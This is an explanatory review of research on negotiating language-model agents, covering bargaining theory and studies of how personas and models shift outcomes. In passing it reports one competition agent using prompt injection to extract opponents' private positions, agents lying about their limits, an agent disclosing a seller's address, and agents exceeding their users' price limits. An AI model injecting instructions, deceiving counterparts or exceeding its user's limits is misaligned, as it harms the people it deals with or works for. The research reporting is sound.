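# Persona bias and strategic manipulation among negotiating language-model agents, and whether incentives can contain them

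## How language-model agents negotiate, and what counts as rational play

A language-model agent (LLM agent) is a large language model that chooses actions and sends messages on behalf of a person, a firm or a role. When two or more agents have conflicting goals and need each other's agreement, they negotiate, usually over price but sometimes over delivery dates, budgets or contract terms. Researchers study these negotiations partly because an agent's behavior can change with its persona, the prompt's description of who it is, even when the task and the money at stake stay the same, and partly because agents sometimes mislead each other, submit false figures or jointly keep prices high when doing so benefits them. Judging either kind of behavior requires some knowledge of how the experiments work and what a rational bargainer would do in them.

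People and firms already delegate some negotiation to AI agents. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that books, buys and negotiates for its user (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, 2026). By late October more than 10 million people had used it, and Meta planned to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps complete (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). In one Facebook Marketplace deal, Muse gave out the seller's pickup address and the buyer turned up at his home unexpectedly (Kinchlow, *Meta AI Shares Seller’s Address*, 2026). US online shops can now run their own agents inside ChatGPT, though a purchase still needs the user's explicit approval (Constantin, *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents*, 2026). Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone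 use AI negotiators for supplier deals with binding terms (PYMNTS, *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t*, 2026).

In many of these cases the other party may well be a human. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a well-documented case of agents trading real goods with each other. The company let copies of its model Claude trade the belongings of 69 employees for a week without human sign-off. In the run that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

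### The parts of an experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to watch two agents haggle over a bag of rice. She picks a model for each side and writes each one a prompt with a persona ("you are a patient, courteous merchant"), a goal ("get the highest price you can") and a private price limit. The seller's agent must not sell below $1.00, the buyer's agent must not pay more than $2.00, and neither sees the other's limit. She also sets up a channel for their messages and a rule for closing a deal. In this game, a deal closes when one side accepts the other's latest offer. If neither has accepted after ten turns, both leave with nothing.

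The closing rule can distort the results badly. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, first measured a 70% success rate for pairs of agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now superseded Meta model. They fixed the software that detected acceptances, ran 30 fresh trials and got 90%. When they read the three remaining failures by hand, they found that two were real agreements the software had missed, one of them because the agent agreed in plain words without writing "ACCEPT". Counting those two as successes puts the true rate near 97%, although the agents' bargaining had not improved.

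This kind of experiment took shape in 2023 and 2024. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa et al., 2023) adapted a classroom exercise in which six parties bargain over five issues in a project such as an airport. Each party has secret scores and a minimum it will accept, and the lead party's final proposal passes only if at least five parties, including the lead and the funder, reach their minimums. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia et al., 2024) is closer to the rice case, with a seller who values an object at 40 and a buyer who values it at 60. Its software split every reply into labelled fields so that it could pass on the offer but not the reasoning. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky et al., 2024) had each of two agents write a private note before every public message. It compared the notes at the end, since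 two agents can both announce an agreement and mean different terms. All three studies used models of the GPT-4 generation or earlier, which have long been replaced, so their scores are a poor guide to present agents, but researchers still use much the same designs.

Most recent experiments are larger or more complicated. In *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty, trade-in and delivery date. PYMNTS reported on an MIT-led competition with over 180,000 negotiations between agents from more than 40 countries. One successful entry used prompt injection, planting text that the other model treats as an instruction, to get opposing agents to reveal their private positions. Agents can therefore leak private information in their messages even when the experimenter has kept their prompts separate.

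### Dividing a dollar of surplus

In the rice example, $1.00 is the seller's reservation price, the lowest it will accept, and $2.00 is the buyer's, the highest it will pay. The $1.00 difference is the surplus, which is the total gain from a deal at any price from $1.00 to $2.00. The price only determines how the buyer and seller split it. At $1.20, the seller gains 20 cents and the buyer gains 80 cents.

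The usual benchmark for the division is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash set out in 1950. Nash asked which division would meet a few conditions: it wastes nothing, it treats parties in equal positions equally, and it depends neither on the units of measurement nor on the presence of options that the parties would not have picked anyway. Only one division meets them all, the one that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. For a price *p* that product is

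(*p* − 1.00) × (2.00 − *p*)

The product of the two sides' gains is 0.16 at a price of $1.20, 0.24 at $1.40 and 0.25 at $1.50, and it falls at higher prices. If both sides value an extra cent equally, the solution is therefore $1.50, an equal split. The economist Ariel Rubinstein got almost the same answer in 1982 from a model in which the two sides take turns making offers and the surplus shrinks with each round of delay. If it shrinks by a tenth each round, whoever proposes first gets about 53 cents of the dollar, and this advantage fades as the loss per round gets smaller.

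The solution changes when a party has an alternative deal. If another customer would pay the seller $1.40, the seller gains only from what it gets above $1.40, and the price with the first buyer shifts to $1.70. A seller that falsely claims to have such a customer also gets $1.70 if the buyer believes it. Nash and Rubinstein both assumed that each side knows what the other stands to gain. Negotiating agents usually don't know this, so an agent can get a better deal by misstating its limit.

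An agent can gain by exaggerating its limit if the two agents trade at the midpoint of their stated limits. If the seller's true limit is $1.00 and the buyer's is $2.00, honest agents trade at $1.50. If the seller states $1.40 instead, the price rises to $1.70 and its gain rises from 50 cents to 70, with the extra 20 cents coming from the buyer. A buyer that states $1.60 to an honest seller lowers the price to $1.30 and also gains an extra 20 cents. Each cent of exaggeration earns half a cent, unless the seller's stated limit exceeds the buyer's, in which case there is no deal.

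That last risk limits how much a sensible agent will lie, but it doesn't make the agent honest. Suppose the seller knows only that the buyer's limit is between $1.00 and $2.00, with every value equally likely, and that the buyer will state it truthfully. The seller's best claim is then about $1.33. Its average gain rises from 25 cents to 33, but the buyer's falls further, from 25 to 11, and a third of the worthwhile deals never happen. Economists call a rule incentive-compatible when each agent does best by reporting truthfully, so the midpoint rule is not incentive-compatible.

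An even split can also be wasteful when agents negotiate over more than one issue. Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other had the reverse values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields 400 points, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. When Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout (also superseded) bargained in free conversation, their deals averaged 75% and 76% of the maximum. Agents would score about the same if they split everything evenly without looking for a better trade, although other mixes of deals could produce the same averages.

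### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium, a separate idea also named after Nash, is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The table below shows both sides' gains from the rice deal, in cents, when each states an honest or a false limit under the midpoint rule. The seller's gain is listed first.

| | Buyer states $2.00 (true) | Buyer states $1.60 (false) |
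|---|---|---|
| **Seller states $1.00 (true)** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Seller states $1.40 (false)** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If both are honest, the seller can raise its earnings from 50 cents to 70 by lying, so mutual honesty is not an equilibrium. If only the seller lies, the buyer can raise its earnings from 30 cents to 50 by lying too. The only equilibrium is for both to lie, and each then earns the same 50 cents as if both had been honest. With bolder lies, such as a false claim of $1.60 by the seller and $1.40 by the buyer, both earn nothing if both lie. If neither agent randomizes, that game has two equilibria, and in each of them one side lies and earns 80 cents while the other tells the truth and earns 20.

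Equilibrium helps test whether an agent responds to payoffs, but it is not a standard of good conduct, because an agent can lie while playing an equilibrium perfectly and an honest agent can look irrational. Departures from equilibrium are also hard to interpret, since the agent may be honest by training, following its persona, or miscalculating. A better test is to change the payoffs and see whether the agent's choice changes. Suppose the experimenter fines every false statement 30 cents, which makes honesty each side's better choice whatever the other does. An agent that keeps lying is then not responding to the payoffs.

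### Persona, model or chance

Suppose a "ruthless" seller's agent gets $1.62 for the rice and a "friendly" one gets $1.48. The difference could be due to the personas, to the agents running on different models, or to luck.

To isolate the effect of a persona, experimenters change only the persona's wording and include a version with no persona for comparison. Bianchi and colleagues did this with two GPT-4 agents, changing the persona in one prompt, leaving the other prompt alone, and running 80 games per pairing. Their findings on pretended desperation and insults come from this set-up. Experimenters also need to account for the agents' roles. In the same team's buying and selling game, most pairs of models settled on a price below the midpoint of 50, so a persona assigned to the buyer would have looked shrewd.

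Comparing models requires keeping the prompt the same and changing only the model. Davidson and colleagues had each model play both sides and both starting positions, then averaged the results. To keep persona effects out of the comparison, they also described the agents as representatives of the parties and removed any mention of gender. Differences between models can be very large. Albayaydh and Zhao ran a sealed-bid auction with three bidders, under a rule that makes an honest bid the best one. The winning bid was exactly truthful in 30 of 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, and in 1 of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B. If the two models had also been given different personas, this gap could have been mistaken for a persona effect.

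Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompts can produce a different bargain each time, and experiments need to be repeated. Abdelnabi and colleagues set that randomness to zero but still played every game 20 times, because the order in which the agents spoke also varied. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often the agents succeed. If the true success rate is 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, and with 80 runs it is still about 11.

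Anthropic tried to separate all three in one market, which it ran four times. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead (newer models have since replaced both). Each setup was run twice to guard against chance. The model clearly affected prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken bike sold to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

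Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the gap shrank to about $1 once Anthropic accounted for that. This evidence is weaker than the result about models because participants chose their own instructions, while Opus was assigned at random. People who ask for a hard bargainer may sell different items or expect different prices. With 69 participants, the study could also have missed a modest persona effect. Anthropic noted a tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that the way people prompt their agents affects how well the agents perform.

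## When an assigned role outweighs the payoffs

The aggressive instructions in Anthropic's market concerned how an agent should bargain. A persona can also suggest what the agent should want, which may conflict with the game's payoffs. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested this conflict with four agents playing an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a group of citizens. Agents with personas almost never settled on joint pollution, even when the payoffs favored it and were listed in the prompt. The paper concludes that an agent's identity can override its incentives. Its results show that the prompt has a very large effect on some models, but they don't show that identity is the reason.

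### The game

Each agent in this game makes a single choice between two options, without bargaining or seeing the other agents' choices. The industrialist can pollute or produce cleanly, the government can regulate or not, the activist can campaign or save its resources, and the citizens can buy cheap products or pay more for green ones. There are 16 possible joint outcomes, and every scenario sets a payoff for each agent in each outcome.

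The 53 scenarios are of two types. In 41 of them, such as a water crisis or a corporate scandal, joint green action is a Nash equilibrium. In the other 12, such as a debt crisis, the equilibrium is joint pollution, where the industrialist pollutes and the other three let it happen. No scenario has both equilibria.

In the debt-crisis scenario, the industrialist's payoffs include these four:

| | Other three choose the cheap option | Other three choose the green option |
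|---|---|---|
| **Pollute** | 15.0 | 9.5 |
| **Produce cleanly** | −0.5 | 3.0 |

In the full table, the lowest payoff for polluting (9.5) exceeds the highest payoff for staying clean (3.0), so an agent that cares only about its payoff can choose to pollute without guessing what the others will do.

The persona describes the head of a large manufacturer and includes the sentence "You prefer profitability and flexibility, but repeated scandals could invite harsh regulation." This gives the agent a reason to pollute and a reason to be cautious. In one run with the payoffs hidden, an agent with this persona accepted that polluting paid more in the short term but still chose clean production, citing its role and its long-term responsibilities. In another run, the same model with the same persona could see the payoffs and chose to pollute because of the 15.0 and 14.0 in the table.

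The industrialist's persona may not be the main obstacle to joint pollution. The activist, whose persona is about building pressure for ambitious climate action, would have to stay quiet. Joint pollution also requires all four agents to take the cheap option at once. If each did so independently 80% of the time, all four would do so together in only 41% of runs.

### What the agents did

Manoranjan and Gaikwad ran every scenario with and without personas, and with the payoffs shown or hidden. They used the open models Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small models from around 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. One model played all four roles in each run, and each scenario ran five times per condition, which gives 205 runs in the green scenarios and 60 in the pollution scenarios. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in an equilibrium, with green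 scenarios first and pollution second.

| Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 95.6 / 6.7 | 97.6 / 0 | 95.6 / 6.7 | 52.7 / 65.0 |
| Qwen-32B | 89.3 / 0 | 74.6 / 0 | 96.1 / 0 | 16.6 / 90.0 |
| Llama-8B | 100 / 0 | 99.5 / 0 | 97.6 / 0 | 93.2 / 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 0 | 90.2 / 0 | 98.0 / 0 | 50.2 / 0 |

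With personas and visible payoffs, none of the 240 runs in the pollution scenarios reached an equilibrium. Without personas, Qwen-7B reached one in 39 of 60 runs and Qwen-32B in 54. Llama and Mistral did not reach one under any condition, so personas can't be the only reason they failed.

The green scenarios are harder to explain. Qwen-32B's rate fell from 96.1% to 16.6% when agents without personas were shown the payoffs. With the payoffs visible throughout, removing the personas cut the rate from 74.6% to the same 16.6%. Joint green action is an equilibrium in these scenarios, so a payoff table might be expected to help a payoff-driven agent find it. Some agents may have held back because they predicted that the others would not go green. But both results would also follow if Qwen-32B simply picks the cheap option when it has no persona and the payoffs are visible. In that condition, all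 four of its agents chose green in only 10 of 265 runs. Its 90% in the pollution scenarios is therefore weak evidence that it worked out the equilibrium.

That 90% also comes from only 12 scenarios, each run five times with low randomness, so the 60 runs carry much less information than 60 separate scenarios would.

These runs may not have ended in joint pollution. Manoranjan and Gaikwad counted every equilibrium in a pollution scenario as joint pollution, but their breakdown of outcomes lists no joint pollution in any condition, including the 54 successful Qwen-32B runs. Either the software mislabelled those outcomes or the agents found some other equilibrium. In the debt crisis, the industrialist pollutes in every equilibrium, but one of the other agents might still have chosen green.

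The claim that personas change which equilibrium the agents select also needs care, because each scenario has either a green or a pollution equilibrium, never both, so the agents never chose between them. Over 99% of the equilibria that agents with personas reached were green, but this share mostly restates the success rates in the table. Without personas and with the payoffs shown, the pollution scenarios accounted for 54 of Qwen-32B's 88 equilibria, or 61%, and 39 of Qwen-7B's 147, or 27%. The paper's text gives 88.6% and 39.6%, which don't match its counts.

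### Was it the persona?

The prompt without a persona did more than leave out the role. It introduced each agent as a numbered player in a strategic game and added an instruction: "Choose an action based on the payoff information provided." The persona prompt only asked for a concrete action. The comparison therefore mixes two changes, losing a role and gaining a goal. (An appendix says that agents who saw the payoffs also had instructions to look for a Nash equilibrium, but the printed persona prompt contains no such line.)

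Even without the personas, the game kept some of its social meaning because the options still had names like POLLUTE and CAMPAIGN. According to the main text, labels such as "Industrialist" also stayed in both conditions, but the appendix shows only player numbers.

An October 2026 experiment suggests that the added instruction could matter a great deal. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units of money each and no persona. Over ten rounds, the agents could pay into a shared "climate account". If the account ended below 120 units, a catastrophe would wipe out everyone's savings with a stated probability. When that probability was zero, paying in lost the agent money and helped nobody, yet four of the five models did it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B contributed about 18 to 21 units per agent and Grok 4.20 contributed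 37, while GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing.

Replacing the climate language with neutral wording changed little. Huynh and colleagues then told the agents that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". At zero risk, Haiku's contribution fell from 18.0 units to 0.3, Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4 and Qwen3's from 18.1 to 4.8, while Grok's barely changed. The agents had been generous without an assigned role, and one sentence about their goal removed most of that generosity in three models. A similar effect may well explain much of the change in the older Qwen models, though the games differ and nobody has checked.

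Even with the goal sentence, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted to the odds of catastrophe, contributing 7.7 units at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%. Haiku and Gemini still contributed about 20 units each at 10% risk, where the group does best on average if nobody contributes. A strong aversion to risk could justify their choice.

Varying the persona and the goal instruction independently would settle the question for the policy game. Manoranjan and Gaikwad came close. In one of their alternative persona prompts, they told agents to maximize their numerical payoff and use the persona only for style. However, they don't report the results for this prompt separately, only how many different outcomes all their wordings produced.

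### Ignoring the payoffs or miscalculating them

Agents with personas still responded to the payoffs. In the pollution scenarios with hidden payoffs, all four agents chose green in 28% to 58% of runs, depending on the model. When the payoffs were visible, at least one agent in every group chose something other than green, whichever of the four models was used, but no group reached an equilibrium.

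Poor calculation probably explains some of the remaining gap. The industrialist's choice in the debt crisis is easy, but finding an equilibrium can take up to 32 comparisons across the 16 rows. The agents had at most 256 tokens, or around 200 words, for their whole answer. Some took shortcuts. In one green scenario, a Llama agent compared the highest and average payoffs of its two options and chose the better one. This worked in that scenario, but the method doesn't account for which choices the other agents are likely to make.

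One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, has been tested directly on its use of payoffs. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) asked it 685 test questions about a different game, in which companies race to develop AI. It looked up the payoff from a single round correctly every time but got only 16.7% of expected-payoff calculations right, so a model like this can read a payoff table and still fail to use it.

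Current frontier models have much less trouble with the arithmetic. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategic games, they broke even against equilibrium play across 27 solved games, and 99% of the time GPT-6 Astra chose an action that gave up nothing. But an agent that can find the better choice may not make it. Huynh and colleagues separately asked their agents whether paying a fair share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. This gap appeared even in agents with no persona.

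### Roles in newer models

No one seems to have repeated the full persona-by-payoff design on current models. Several 2026 studies cover parts of it, and the largest persona effects in those studies come from roles that specify what the agent should value.

Pham and colleagues had language models play company executives in an AI race, each with one of six personas ranging from very cautious to very risk-seeking. In each round, a company could develop safely or go faster and risk losing everything if it won. Switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points across seven models, including 81.6 points for Claude Opus 5, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Among 341 human players, by contrast, risk preference measured before the game had almost no relation to how often they chose the unsafe option. A bold persona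 therefore acts more like an instruction to take risks than like a person's risk preference.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) used even shorter roles to create groups of five GPT-6 Luna agents with a set number of cooperators and defectors. It told each agent to care either about the whole group or only about its own score. The scoring was the same for every agent.

How the prompt describes the other party can matter too. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) offered a model the option of letting its own instance shut down so that another would gain 10,000 credits. GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted when the prompt called the other instance its "continuation" but almost never when the prompt called it a "fork", although the rest of the description was the same. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behavior in such situations changes easily with framing,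 so this result may not carry over to other settings.

Vaguer personas have weaker effects. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a set of decisions from the board game Ludo, instructions such as "play aggressively" were generally unreliable. When a Claude Haiku model could either capture a piece or make a safe move, telling it to play safely raised its capture rate from 66% to 88%. The greedy persona, which named a concrete aim, to advance toward home, had the strongest effects overall. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), personas built from age, occupation and other demographic traits left the main results qualitatively unchanged. These findings make it hard to defend a general rule that identity outweighs incentives.

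### Small changes in wording

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven wordings of their personas. Some changed only the phrasing or swapped "Industrialist" for "Business Leader", while others cut the role to a label or exaggerated it into a stereotype. The seven wordings produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 distinct outcomes per scenario, depending on the model, and up to five in some scenarios.

These averages are hard to interpret without knowing how much outcomes vary when the same wording is repeated. The paper finds no significant difference between the models, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of wording from ordinary randomness. Some wordings also changed the agent's goal, so different outcomes are to be expected.

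Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, provide cleaner evidence. They had two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side earns more in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The persona always described a strategic player trying to maximize its payoff, and only the layout changed. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph. The gap between layouts was about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. Each version ran 30 times, so the largest gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Newer models have replaced these four, and the results varied so widely that they give little basis for predicting how sensitive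 the next model will be to layout.

### Choosing a persona responsibly

Manoranjan and Gaikwad, who published the work at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, argue that these findings make persona choice a governance decision. They want developers to document the personas and payoff formats they use, test systems under several configurations, and stop presenting the output as a neutral simulation. Ye and colleagues add that the amount of testing should depend on the claim, from modest checks for a simulation that only suggests a hypothesis to the most extensive for one that recommends a policy. They concede that testing every variation would cost too much, so they suggest that researchers start with the variations most likely to change the conclusion and state which ones they left out.

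A socially minded bias may be what people want. Manoranjan and Gaikwad grant that personas can support "value-aligned" agents, even though personas also make agents less responsive to incentives. This is a reasonable defense of the bias in an agent that acts in the world. A company, for example, might be glad that its purchasing agent passes up a profitable but dirty supplier.

A simulation is a poor test of incentives if its agents follow their assigned roles regardless of the payoffs. Suppose a ministry tests a carbon tax on simulated industrialists whose personas lead them to choose clean production with or without the tax. The tax will look effective whether or not it would change what real firms do. Trials of fines face the same problem, because a fine also works by changing the payoffs.

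A cooperative habit does not always benefit others, even in agents that act in the world. The contributions that Huynh and colleagues saw when there was no risk of catastrophe protected nobody. Generous agents can also lose out to less generous ones, which keep more by paying less into a shared account. When the team simulated a single group of six in which agents copied higher earners, Qwen3-235B did best because it tended to contribute less than its partners. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. At moderate and high risk in mixed populations of 30, the same process instead favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always pays exactly its fair share.

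## How personality prompts change who wins a bargain

The personas in the policy game set the agents' priorities. In price bargaining, a persona usually doesn't change the goal, since a seller wants a high price, a buyer wants a low one, and each has a fixed reservation price. But a personality prompt can still change an agent's opening offer, how fast it concedes and whether it walks out, and therefore who gets most of the surplus.

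In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues got a GPT-4 agent to earn more by begging. Its prompt read: "You must fake being desperate. Supplicate and beg to get more resources." Against a GPT-4 agent with no persona, this raised its payoff by 20%. (One participant in Anthropic's market had a similar idea and asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck".)

A second prompt told the agent to be cunning and to humiliate and insult its opponent. In one game, the two agents had to agree on how to split $100 or both got nothing. The insulting agent won 82% of the games that had a winner, whereas without a persona it almost never got more than half. But its average payoff was about $49, about the same as without the persona, because more aggressive play sometimes ended in no deal. The win rate excludes those failures because a game in which both sides got nothing counted as a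 tie.

Both prompts also told the agent to get more, so they gave it a goal as well as a manner. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the distinction between winning more often and earning more on average matters just as much in later studies.

### Tough sellers and generous buyers

Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of Bianchi's buying and selling game in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*. As before, the item was worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, and the agents had at most ten turns. They used six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and newer models have since replaced all six. Each agent had one of six personalities or none, and a price above 50 counted as a win for the seller. The table shows the results of 1,737 games.

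| Persona | Seller's win rate | Average price when selling | Buyer's win rate | Average price when buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 55.96 | 63% | 46.38 |
| Cunning | 64% | 55.08 | 62% | 47.04 |
| Selfish | 51% | 51.57 | 55% | 49.04 |
| Desperate | 44% | 47.50 | 61% | 46.74 |
| None | 33% | 47.54 | 48% | 50.99 |
| Cooperative | 16% | 43.88 | 42% | 52.39 |
| Altruistic | 15% | 43.63 | 44% | 52.33 |

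Competitive sellers got a price about 12 higher than altruistic ones did, a difference of over 60% of the surplus of 20. The buyer's persona moved the price half as much. Some of this effect is agents following instructions, because the altruistic persona tells a seller to put the buyer's interests first, even at its own expense, and accepting a low price does that.

Desperation helped buyers but left the sellers' average price unchanged, possibly because of how the sellers' prompt was worded. The only desperate-seller prompt the paper prints told the agent to beg in order to spend less, which is a buyer's aim.

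Jeon and colleagues also reported the seller's win rate and the average price for every pairing of seven seller personas with seven buyer personas. Sellers did best when they were competitive or cunning and the buyer was altruistic or cooperative, and prices dropped sharply when the personalities were reversed. A persona that does well against a generous opponent may therefore gain much less against a tough one.

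The individual cells are less reliable than the overall pattern. Each of the 49 pairings has only about 35 games, spread over 36 combinations of models, so small differences between neighboring cells mean little.

The scoring counted failed negotiations as draws, and the paper lists the average price of a draw as exactly 50, so the results don't show whether tough personas lost more deals. Some agents also ignored their price limits. Sellers running on Gemini 1.5 Flash won or drew about a tenth of their games but averaged only 40.07 overall, so their other sales must have averaged less than the item cost them. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* similarly describes a buyer's agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user hoped to spend $500. Part of a persona's apparent effect on price could come from agents breaking their price limits rather than from better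 bargaining.

### A better price or a deal at all

A tough persona is worth having only if it doesn't lose too many deals. Suppose a friendly seller always closes the rice deal at $1.50, and a tough seller gets $1.62 whenever it closes. The tough seller earns more on average only if it closes more than about 81% of its deals.

In the MIT-led competition reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now superseded model. Another model then rated how warm each prompt was. Across about 120,000 negotiations, warmer agents reached more deals but claimed less in the deals they reached, while more dominant agents claimed more. In negotiations over several issues, such as a lease or a job, the extra deals more than made up for the weaker terms, so warm agents earned more overall. According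 to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* (2026), many participants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. However, the competition didn't assign warmth at random, and people who write warm prompts may write better prompts in other ways.

In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026), buyer and seller agents reached almost no agreements when both were given a disagreeable personality. The prompt for this personality was a list of adjectives: very unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. The models, from 2024 and 2025, already reached few agreements without a persona.

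An agent with this prompt might be responding to the hostile words rather than to the trait they describe. To test this, Keluskar and colleagues wrote a neutral paraphrase that described the agent as direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. If the hostile words caused the whole effect, the agreement rate should have returned to normal under the paraphrase. The table shows the percentage of the 100 negotiations in each condition that ended in a deal.

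| Model | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable, hostile words | Disagreeable, neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 71 | 1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18 | 26 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

The neutral wording still produced more than half of the original drop in all three models. That share is probably too high, because the hostile prompt had already pushed agreement as low as it could go. The paraphrase also changed the meaning by dropping the selfishness, and "skeptical of consensus" is itself a reason not to agree. So the control shows that hostile words are not the whole cause, but it doesn't isolate a personality trait.

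The disagreeable agents did negotiate. GPT-4o agents with the hostile prompt moved from their opening offer in 90% of runs, close to the usual 95%, but almost never accepted a deal. When Keluskar and colleagues told GPT-4o agents never to accept, the agents moved from their opening offer in only 63% of runs. Since both sides had the same personality and the study measured agreement rather than price, it can't show which side would have gained if only one had been hostile.

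### The same persona in English and Korean

A firm may test a persona in English and then use it in other languages. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) checked whether this is safe, using two agents running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, a much newer model than those above. The agents haggled in English or Korean over 12 items from US classified ads. The buyer was cooperative, headstrong or had no persona, and in half the runs the seller's prompt included "You need the cash quickly." They ran each combination three times and got 430 usable negotiations. They measured agreement, prices, concessions and politeness, then repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

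| Buyer's persona | Gemini, English | Gemini, Korean | Qwen, English | Qwen, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6 | 98.6 | 48.6 | 63.9 |
| None | 25.0 | 73.6 | 22.2 | 36.1 |
| Headstrong | 34.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 | 45.8 |

With Gemini, the persona effects differed between English and Korean. Compared with having no persona, a cooperative one raised the agreement rate by 74 points in English and 25 in Korean. A headstrong persona raised it by 9 points in English but lowered it by 14 in Korean. With Qwen, the effects were nearly the same in both languages. The cooperative persona added 26 points in English and 28 in Korean, and the headstrong one added 11 in English and 10 in Korean. Qwen's agreement rate was higher in Korean by a similar amount for every kind of buyer, though the overall increase was barely distinguishable from zero. Whether a persona's effect carries over between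 languages may therefore depend on the model.

Headstrong buyers sometimes agreed more often than buyers with no persona. Each agent had a private target price, and buyers without a persona often treated theirs as a hard limit and walked away. Headstrong buyers were instructed to concede slowly, and only when this seemed necessary "to avoid losing the deal entirely", which gave them a reason to save the deal. In Korean, Gemini's headstrong buyers walked away about as often as buyers with no persona, but many more of them used up all 16 turns without agreeing.

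Comparing prices is harder because each condition produced a different set of deals. Cooperative buyers using Gemini are an exception, since they reached a deal in at least 35 of 36 runs in every condition. If the buyer hoped to pay $100 and the seller hoped for $200, their average results would correspond to a price of about $194 in English and $170 in Korean. When the seller needed cash, the prices would be about $175 and $143. Needing cash weakened the seller's position, whereas Bianchi's agent had gained by pretending to be in need.

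Buyers' opening offers were almost the same in both languages, so the difference arose later, mainly because Korean-speaking sellers conceded more. These sellers also softened their rejections and counteroffers more often, according to another model's labels of the transcripts. But the persona instructions were translated along with the conversation, and the buyer and seller always used the same language. The experiment doesn't show whether the Korean conversation changed the bargaining or the translated instructions were stronger or weaker than the originals.

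### Persona against model

Jeon and colleagues varied both personas and models, and by a rough comparison, the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of persona. Sellers' average prices ranged from 40.07 with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 55.05 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap of 15, compared with 12 between the best and worst personas. For buyers, both gaps were about 6. Personas affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet the most and GPT-4 Turbo the least.

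In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents traded books in a small market. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different Claude models and different instructions, and found that changing the model affected negotiating outcomes more than changing the instructions. This is better evidence than the results of Anthropic's earlier market, where participants chose their own instructions. The result still depends on which instructions and models a study compares, and a prompt that tells an agent to be cruel would probably have a larger effect than one that tells it to be firm.

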